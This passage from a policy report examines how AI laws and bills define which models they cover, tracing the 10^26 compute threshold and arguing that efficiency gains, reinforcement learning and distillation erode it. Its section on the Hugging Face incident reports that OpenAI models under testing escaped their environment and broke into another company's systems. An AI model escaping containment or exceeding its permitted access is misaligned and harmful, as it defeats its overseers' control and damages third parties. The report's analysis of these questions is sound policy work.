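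The definitions in Illinois's law and in two federal bills do not mention transformers, language models or tokens either. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest to describing present technology. It defines an AI model as a set of "parameter values or weights" calculated through machine learning, and its definition of AI gives neural networks as an example. This wording excludes programs whose rules people write by hand, such as ICOT's, but SB 53 would exclude them too, because nobody "trains" such programs.

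In July, Obernolte replaced the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops the draft's definition. It borrows one from a 2020 federal statute that describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The EU AI Act uses more of today's vocabulary, but mainly where it does little to limit what the law covers. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The list includes the number of parameters, the size of the training data ("for example measured through tokens"), and the kinds of input and output, with large language models as an example. It also includes test results and the number of users, so the Commission could still designate a model without tokens or parameters.

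President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, described the models of its time most closely. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that "generally uses self-supervision", has at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious security risk. Self-supervision means training in which the data itself supplies the right answers, as in next-word prediction. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University had used almost the same wording about self-supervision in 2021, when they introduced the term "foundation model".

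The word "generally" meant that self-supervision was not required, but the parameter minimum was mandatory. A model with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition even if it was dangerous. The order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which made the parameter count nearly redundant for dense transformers. Under the six-operations formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, and developers were using far fewer. The parameter count would have mattered more if the Commerce Department had later lowered the compute threshold, because small models would still have fallen outside the definition.

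### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did define AI by technique. It covered software that used at least one method from a list in Annex I to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as inference engines and expert systems
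- statistical methods, search and optimization

This list was unlikely to miss a new kind of AI, since it included nearly every known method and the Commission would have had the power to add others. But it covered too much. A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales from past sales uses a statistical method to make a prediction, so on a literal reading it counted as an AI system.

The final act, adopted in 2024, has no such list. It defines an AI system by function, as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition. SB 53 defines an AI model in very similar terms. Machine learning and logic-based methods now appear in a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own.

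The new definition was vague enough that in February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which simple programs it excludes, such as those for basic data processing. Koops associated technology-neutral rules with this kind of legal uncertainty.

The 2021 proposal's focus on particular uses of AI became outdated before its list of techniques did. The proposal attached most duties to uses such as screening job applicants, and had no special rules for a model that could perform thousands of tasks. The technique list in Annex I would have covered ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, because it uses deep learning, but the proposal contained few suitable duties for its developer. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

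Those rules mention self-supervision only as an example. They define a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "including where" its developer trained it with self-supervision on a large amount of data. A model trained another way could therefore also qualify.

### What the EU's compute figures decide

The EU applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to meet it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that a developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model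 below 10^25 under the criteria in Annex XIII. The threshold therefore determines which developers must notify the Commission, which Rijo notes they must do within two weeks of crossing it, but it does not by itself settle which models the rules cover.

In December 2023, the Commission justified the 10^25 threshold by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

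The Commission uses a second compute threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A draft published that April had used 10^22. The guidelines allow exceptions. For example, a model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

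The Commission linked 10^23 floating-point operations to the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A recital in the act treats models of at least that size, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, as sufficiently general. The size and compute tests give different results for the two small models in the Commission's worked examples. The one with 3.8 billion parameters is large enough for the recital but falls short of the compute figure, while the one with 600 million meets the compute figure but is too small for the recital. A billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations.

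The list of outputs is tied more closely to current products than anything in the act itself is. A future model that mainly controlled robots or designed molecules would fall outside the indicative test, although it might still meet the act's definition. The Commission can fix this fairly easily because it can revise guidelines without new legislation. Both compute figures were unchanged in October 2026, when Rijo described them.

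### How the American definitions changed

California's first attempt to regulate these models was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

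New York's RAISE Act originally used the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Naming this technique broadened the law, because a distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability while using far less compute. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced these tests with California's new definition, which does not mention distillation.

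SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no cost test for models. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents.

Replacing a cost test with a revenue test changes which models and companies a law covers. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. SB 53 covers the model, but SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have excluded it because it cost too little. As computing becomes cheaper, a cost test excludes more models above 10^26 operations. Another Illinois General Assembly bill covers models that either use more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million. It would cover both the $80 million model and a $150 million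 model that used only 5 × 10^25 operations.

The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, but it applies to the company. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A company with $200 million in annual revenue that spent $2 billion on developing AI over three years would be large under this bill but not under SB 53. A spending test makes sense for AI because investors can fund enormous training runs long before revenue from customers could cover them.

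South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

The last column of the table shows how easily a dangerous new kind of model could fall outside each text. "High" means the definition requires a feature that such a model might lack. "Medium" generally means the text requires no particular design feature, but coverage depends on a compute figure. "Low" means officials can also cover a model for other reasons.

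| Law or bill | Status | Technique named in the definition | Compute figure | Other tests | Dependence on present design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Replaced by the final act | Machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics and others | None | How people use the system | Medium |
| EU AI Act, final | In force, with duties phased in | Self-supervision, as an example | 10^25 | Capability and the Annex XIII criteria | Low |
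| EU guidelines | Published July 2025, not binding | None | 10^23 | Language, image or video output | Medium |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Self-supervision, "generally" | 10^26 | Tens of billions of parameters, security risk | High |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Fine-tuning, for modified models | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Medium |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for extra duties | Medium |
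| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended March 2026 | Distillation, for some models | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Medium |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect January 2027 | None required | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for extra duties | Medium |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | None required | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for extra duties | Medium |
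| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Machine learning | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for extra duties | Medium |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, September 2026 | None required | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending | Medium |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | None | 10^26 | How advanced and risky the system is | Medium |

The 2021 EU proposal is a borderline case. It covered only systems built with a listed technique, but the list was so broad that the proposal earns a medium grade. The table also doesn't show that, among laws with a medium grade, those with a low threshold leave out fewer models than those with a high one.

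No text in the table requires a model to be a transformer to be covered, so the criticism that AI law is written around transformers is mostly wrong. A better criticism of the American laws is that their frontier rules exclude any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

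### How 10^26 spread

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to keep that definition up to date. Until then, companies had to report any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

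The temporary figure outlasted the order, and SB 1047, SB 53, the Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act all repeat the quoted phrase word for word. SB 1047 also repeated the order's figures for large computing clusters, 10^20 operations a second and network connections above 100 gigabits a second. SB 53 and the Illinois law took their definition of a model weight from SB 1047 almost unchanged. The shared wording almost certainly means that the legislatures copied one another rather than each calculating that 10^26 was the right number.

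The three state definitions copy the order's general figure but omit its lower figure, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. The order included that exception because a much smaller model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen, and it was the only exception that reflected a specific danger.

The reasons that officials gave were mostly reasons for having some high threshold, or for matching another state:

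- The 2023 order did not explain its figure. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and the figure had no strong technical basis.
- When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, with the same compute figure but lighter duties. SB 53's findings refer to tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies, which doesn't explain why the line should be at 10^26 and not, for example, 3 × 10^25.
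- Governor Kathy Hochul of New York complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments addressed this by following California.
- Illinois modeled its bill on the other two states' laws. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It’s Only the First Step*, reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard.
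- The federal draft's provisions "closely track" those of the three states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act goes further than the others by setting out what the figure should achieve. It should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But the bill starts from 10^26 without showing that this figure does so, and officials could only raise it.

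The choice of 10^26 was not explained, but in 2023 it was a reasonable guess at how much compute the next generation of models would use. No existing model had reached that figure, so the government could prepare without immediately burdening anyone. A legislature that adopted the same figure in 2026 needed a different argument, because some models had passed it by then.

### Copying, entrenchment and the value of uniform rules

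The spread of 10^26 looks much like adoption in Arthur's model, with legislatures as the adopters. They changed many of the other tests, replacing training cost with revenue and then adding spending, but kept 10^26. SB 53 also directs the state officials who review its definitions to align them with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^26, California would have another reason to keep it.

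This is evidence of copying, but not yet of entrenchment. The three state laws are very new, and two had not taken effect by December 2026. The EU chose a different number, and its Commission raised the threshold in its draft guidelines tenfold within three months, so legislators and officials are not all committed to one figure.

Changing the threshold should also be much cheaper than retraining typists or replacing six million terminals. A company that can calculate whether its model used 10^26 operations can use the same calculation for 10^25 or 10^27. A new threshold would impose duties on any companies it brought into scope, but little would change for those already covered.

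As with MTOPS, the unit may be harder to change than the threshold, because all the current laws in the table count training operations and companies are building their compliance systems around that count. However, the EU act counts floating-point operations, while the American laws count "integer or floating-point operations". If developers learned to train large models mainly with integers, those operations would count in California but, on a literal reading, not in the EU.

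Uniform rules help developers, who can prepare one safety plan for several states, and legislators in small states, who can use the work of larger ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI supported Illinois's bill and said the three states were starting to create a "de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. OpenAI has an interest in avoiding 50 different sets of rules, but its framework shows that a company can meet three states' requirements with one document.

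Most of this saving comes from similar duties and a common method of counting, and less comes from having the same threshold. A developer whose model used 4 × 10^25 operations can compare that total with the EU's and California's thresholds in a few seconds, but would have to calculate the total twice if the two places counted different stages of training.

States can also use the same rule for who is covered while testing different duties. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, gave them 72 hours and required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Officials will be able to compare how these rules work for the same companies.

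They cannot learn much about the threshold this way, because all three states use the same one. Cowan's theory supports trying more than one option while nobody knows which is best, and a single federal figure would reduce the variety further. The Great American AI Act draft has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. A rival group in Congress wants federal rules to be "a floor – not a ceiling", as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

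For now, the most useful comparison is between the United States and the EU. Developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations have extra duties in the EU and none under the American frontier laws. If developers regularly find serious dangers in those models through their EU risk assessments, the American threshold is probably too high. If they rarely find any, the EU may be requiring a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

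## Measurements: does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Training compute is still a rough guide to what a model can do. But by December 2026 the American threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separated the most capable models from the rest, because Anthropic had released leading models trained with fewer operations.

### The original case and an early critic

When Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, larger training runs were producing more capable models. Compute was also a practical measure because developers could estimate it before training and small companies could not afford much of it. Even then, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changed.

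By a rough calculation, training one model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs more than most start-ups can spend on it. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at full speed. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed and rents chips for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold costs a tenth as much, or about $14 million.

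Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small recent models often outperform large older ones, such as Falcon 180B from 2023. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the six-operations formula. Llama 3 8B, which Hooker named as one of the better small models, came out a year later with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth as many.

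Hooker's examples are strong evidence against keeping the same compute threshold for many years, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models from the same year, because a developer can usually still get a better model with the same methods by using more compute. Hooker also favored thresholds that change over time, so her position was closer to Heim and Koessler's than the tone of the debate suggests.

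### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and considerably less for many of them. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in ability. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

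Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs may on its own miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also expected AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so models might improve faster even if training runs did not grow much.

Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, which is a reason for some caution. But McCandlish also supported a lower threshold and said it might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to publish this information.

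The statements give no totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular model used 9 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold, or 9 × 10^24, just below it. The disclosure is therefore much stronger evidence against the American threshold than against the European one, which may still cover most of these models.

They also don't explain exactly what Anthropic counted. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear whether it includes other computing that contributes to a model, such as having a larger model write its training text. Two developers could use the same amount of computing and report different totals if they count such work differently.

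Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with higher totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines of models. If Nesov is right, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses others that led the field in some respect when they came out. SB 53 requires a published report for each new frontier model, so it would not require one for a leading model below the threshold, even from a company that the law covers.

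### Outside estimates and the number of models covered

Developers usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders work backward from prices, chips and speed. Nesov's own estimate shows how unreliable this can be. It originally gave Anthropic's Opus 4 models 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens for each parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all:

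6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of guesses are plausible, but the older estimate put the models at three times the American threshold and the newer one puts them below it. A regulator relying on such estimates could easily be wrong about which models the law covers. The developer knows the real total, so the law has to require the developer to report it or let somebody check it.

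The same problem affects forecasts of how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Both forecasts suggested that a fixed threshold would soon cover many more than the few leading models.

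Anthropic's disclosure makes that less urgent. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the threshold will grow about twentyfold in four years, or 2.1 times a year. If outsiders had overestimated every developer's compute by a factor of four, as Nesov did for Opus, and training runs grow fourfold each year, the projection would be a year early. There would then be about five models above the threshold in 2026 instead of ten. The real correction is probably smaller, because McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

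Epoch AI also says its projections of how many models will exceed a threshold are likely to be too low, because as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, more of the models above it are obscure ones that nobody documents publicly. For now, though, the capable models that the 10^26 threshold misses seem to be a bigger problem than the harmless ones it covers.

### A fixed ability needs less compute each year

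A legislature could want a compute threshold to mark a certain level of ability or to cover only the few largest training runs. Over time, the first aim requires lowering the threshold, while the second requires raising it.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale of ability, which let them compare old and new models even if the models never took the same test. The method does not assume that ability grows with compute, so they could also use the scale to study how much compute a given score requires. They estimated that this amount falls to about a sixth each year.

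At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability after t years is

compute needed = starting compute / 6^t

An ability that would have required 10^26 operations in late 2023 requires 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in late 2026. The requirement falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. At the chip price used above, the cost falls from $140 million to about $640,000.

The table compares this with a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run. For illustration only, the table uses an assumed largest run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 2023, tripling every year.

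| End of year | Threshold that follows a fixed ability | Largest training run | Threshold at one-tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A legislature that wants to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering its compute threshold, and eventually the law covers university laboratories and small companies. A legislature that wants to regulate only a few large developers has to keep raising its threshold, and the original ability becomes available to developers the law doesn't cover. By the end of 2026, the second threshold is about 290 times the first, so leaving the figure at 10^26 achieves neither aim for long.

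Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could manage that many, which is the appeal of tying the threshold to the largest runs. But the count doesn't measure how dangerous the models below the threshold have become.

Which aim is better depends on the danger. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out that efficiency gains let more people afford an existing ability, while the richest developers use the same gains to reach new abilities first. If those developers discover a danger early enough, society has some time to prepare defenses before others can reproduce it. This is a reason to watch the largest training runs. But watching them works poorly for a danger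 that defenses can't remove, such as help with making a pathogen, because a model with that ability remains dangerous however old and cheap it is.

### How certain is the sixfold rate?

The result depends heavily on how quickly developers become more efficient. If they became three times as efficient each year, the 2023 ability would still require 3.7 × 10^24 operations in late 2026. At a tenfold rate, it would require 10^23. At all three rates, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls below the EU's threshold within three years, so the decline is much more certain than its size.

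A single rate also leaves out differences between large and small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of the network saves about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, small developers gain less than the average rate suggests, and dangerous abilities spread more slowly than the table implies.

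Errors in outside compute estimates could also affect the rate. If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor every year, the error would cancel out when they compared years, and the rate would not change. If their overestimates grew over time, developers' efficiency was improving faster than outsiders thought. Kaplan's statement that public estimates were typically too high is consistent with either case.

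Some evidence suggests that progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

The fast decline may have been a one-time change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The change may also reflect larger training runs, which would use more compute and so would not count as efficiency. Less than a year of data from one company is too little to base a legal threshold on, but a legislature that assumes a steady sixfold rate could overestimate how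 long its figure will last.

### Reinforcement learning

An operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one spent on pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from whether its attempts succeed, not from each token of a text. Kaplan's data show how much reinforcement learning can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The companies measured loss on different texts, and Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so small differences in these numbers mean little, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is harder to dismiss.

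These comparisons cover only pretraining, while the EU and California also count reinforcement learning toward the total. o3 could therefore have a larger total than GPT-4.5, in which case the laws would rank the two correctly. But Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less total training compute for GPT-5, the more capable model, because improving models through reinforcement learning now took less compute. Like the estimates for Claude, this is an outside estimate and could be wrong. If it is right, even a count that includes reinforcement learning ranks GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

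Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. That is roughly when developers started to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. The timing is some evidence that these methods contributed to the speedup, although many other things changed in the same period.

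Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to predict. A developer can calculate pretraining compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens. But it may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, so it may not know the total compute when training begins. This weakens one of the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler emphasized.

### Distillation

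Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability more directly, because the small model imitates a large one that has already been trained. The small model learns from the large model's answers or its probabilities for each next token, so it doesn't need to learn everything from raw text.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so American laws cover the model. The developer then uses it to generate 10^13 tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so this adds 2 × 10^25 operations. Training a small model with 5 × 10^10 parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10^24.

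Training the small model took 3 percent of the American threshold. If the developer also counts the operations used to generate its training text, the total is 2.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. A recital in the EU act counts the generation of training data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. Neither figure includes the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model.

A distilled model usually imitates the larger original well on tasks like those in its training text but less well on others, so the two are rarely equal. Someone also has to train the original first. A compute threshold can therefore still identify where a new ability first appears, but it is much less useful for tracking the ability afterward.

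### Computing at the time of use

A model can also become more effective after training is complete. Suppose it solves a difficult programming problem in 20 percent of attempts, and software can check whether a solution works. If the user lets it make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

For a model with 10^11 active parameters that uses 50,000 tokens per attempt, the ten attempts take about 10^17 operations. That is a billionth of the American threshold, and none of it counts as training. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no automatic check. But reasoning models use the same principle when they write out a long chain of thought and test several approaches before answering.

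A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user has. A company with thousands of chips can get more out of a model than a hobbyist can, although the model's training compute is the same for both. A training compute threshold doesn't reflect this difference, and neither does a single test of the model unless the testers use as much compute on each task as a determined user would.

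When people run many copies of one model, a training threshold misses their combined power, much as the MTOPS limit missed clusters.

### Models that are not ordinary transformers

Developers have tried many alternatives to the standard transformer. Training operations can still be counted for all of them, because every large model still runs on chips that do digital arithmetic. However, some alternatives make the usual shortcut for estimating that count inaccurate, or change how capable a model becomes with a given number of operations.

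Hybrid models replace some transformer layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Older language networks also kept such a summary, but the newer layers can process a whole text in parallel during training. Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 20 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 6.7 × 10^24 operations, and it works well here because these layers also use each parameter about once per token. Nvidia found that its hybrids were about as accurate as similar transformers and generated text up to three times as fast, so the larger benefit comes when the model is used.

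Diffusion language models start with a text in which every word is hidden and fill in the words over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took 1.1 × 10^23 operations, barely above the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The model was competitive with Llama 3 8B on a range of tests with about a sixth of the training compute, but the two were trained on different data, so the design may not be the reason.

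The six-operations formula works less well for looped models, which run some of their layers many times for each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues described one with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). The formula gives 1.7 × 10^22 operations, which is too low because the model repeated its central layers about 32 times on average during training. A developer could get the right total by counting the operations the chips performed. Users can also let the model repeat those layers more often on hard problems, which again moves computing from training to use.

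These are all far below 10^26 operations, so they can't show how a new design would perform at the frontier. Leading developers publish little about the designs of their largest models. Alternative designs are currently a smaller problem for compute thresholds than better training methods for models with fairly ordinary designs.

Unlike the MTOPS formula, current AI laws give operations on short and long numbers the same weight. Nesov notes that older AI chips perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. A developer that can train in 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips could therefore reach 10^26 operations in less than a quarter of the time it would need with 16-bit numbers. This makes an unchanged threshold cheaper to cross, so it gradually becomes less useful for sparing small companies.

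### Do developers stay below thresholds on purpose?

There is no good public evidence that any AI developer has made a model smaller to avoid a compute threshold. Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP are not such evidence, because Kaplan attributes their low totals to algorithmic progress, and training with less compute saves money with or without a law.

Avoidance would also be hard to detect. Economists who study thresholds usually look for a cluster of cases just below the line. France, for example, has many more companies with 49 employees than with 50, because extra legal duties begin at 50. Researchers would need the training compute totals of many models to do the same for AI, and developers rarely publish them. With perhaps ten models a year near the American threshold, two or three just below it could be a coincidence.

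The absence of evidence of avoidance is only mildly reassuring, since American frontier laws are new and their duties are fairly light. Stricter duties would make avoidance more attractive. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Current laws partly avoid this by counting training compute from both.

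### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. People disagree about why the incident did not trigger the duty.

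According to IT之家, McCandlish thought the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. This is possible, because SB 53 covers only models above that threshold. But McCandlish works for an OpenAI competitor and was arguing for a lower threshold at the time, and his claim is hard to check because OpenAI keeps its training compute secret.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is a more likely explanation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the "reporting threshold". SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody reported any of these at Hugging Face.

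The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the incident happened during an internal evaluation of cybersecurity skills, which is not quite a test for deception. Officials could have argued about whether the incident fit this category, but they had reasonable grounds to decide it didn't.

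Other people's complaints about the law also suggest that the threshold is not the problem. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. But SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, so signing it would not have helped if the models had used too little compute. OpenAI, which knows how much compute its models used, asked California to make developers monitor models for serious security breaches during training and evaluation. That requirement could cover OpenAI's own models without a lower threshold if they were already above 10^26.

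The models may also have been below California's threshold of 10^26, in which case the law would not have covered them however much harm they caused. But even if California had used the EU's figure of 10^25, the incident probably still wouldn't have met the injury requirements for reporting.

OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. The EU has a lower compute threshold and different incident rules, so we can't tell from this case which difference mattered. California's officials have since proposed changing the reporting rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development, including before release.

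## Which design features keep a rule fitting

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds that frontier AI laws and bills govern developers in similar ways but differ in what they cover. Legislators can draft these scope rules in several ways that make them less likely to become outdated. Some have been tried in older laws, including powers to amend a figure, expiry dates and size limits for companies. Others, such as thresholds that move with the largest training run, are supported mainly by argument rather than experience.

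### A power to amend and a duty to review

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold without a new statute, by issuing a regulation called a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

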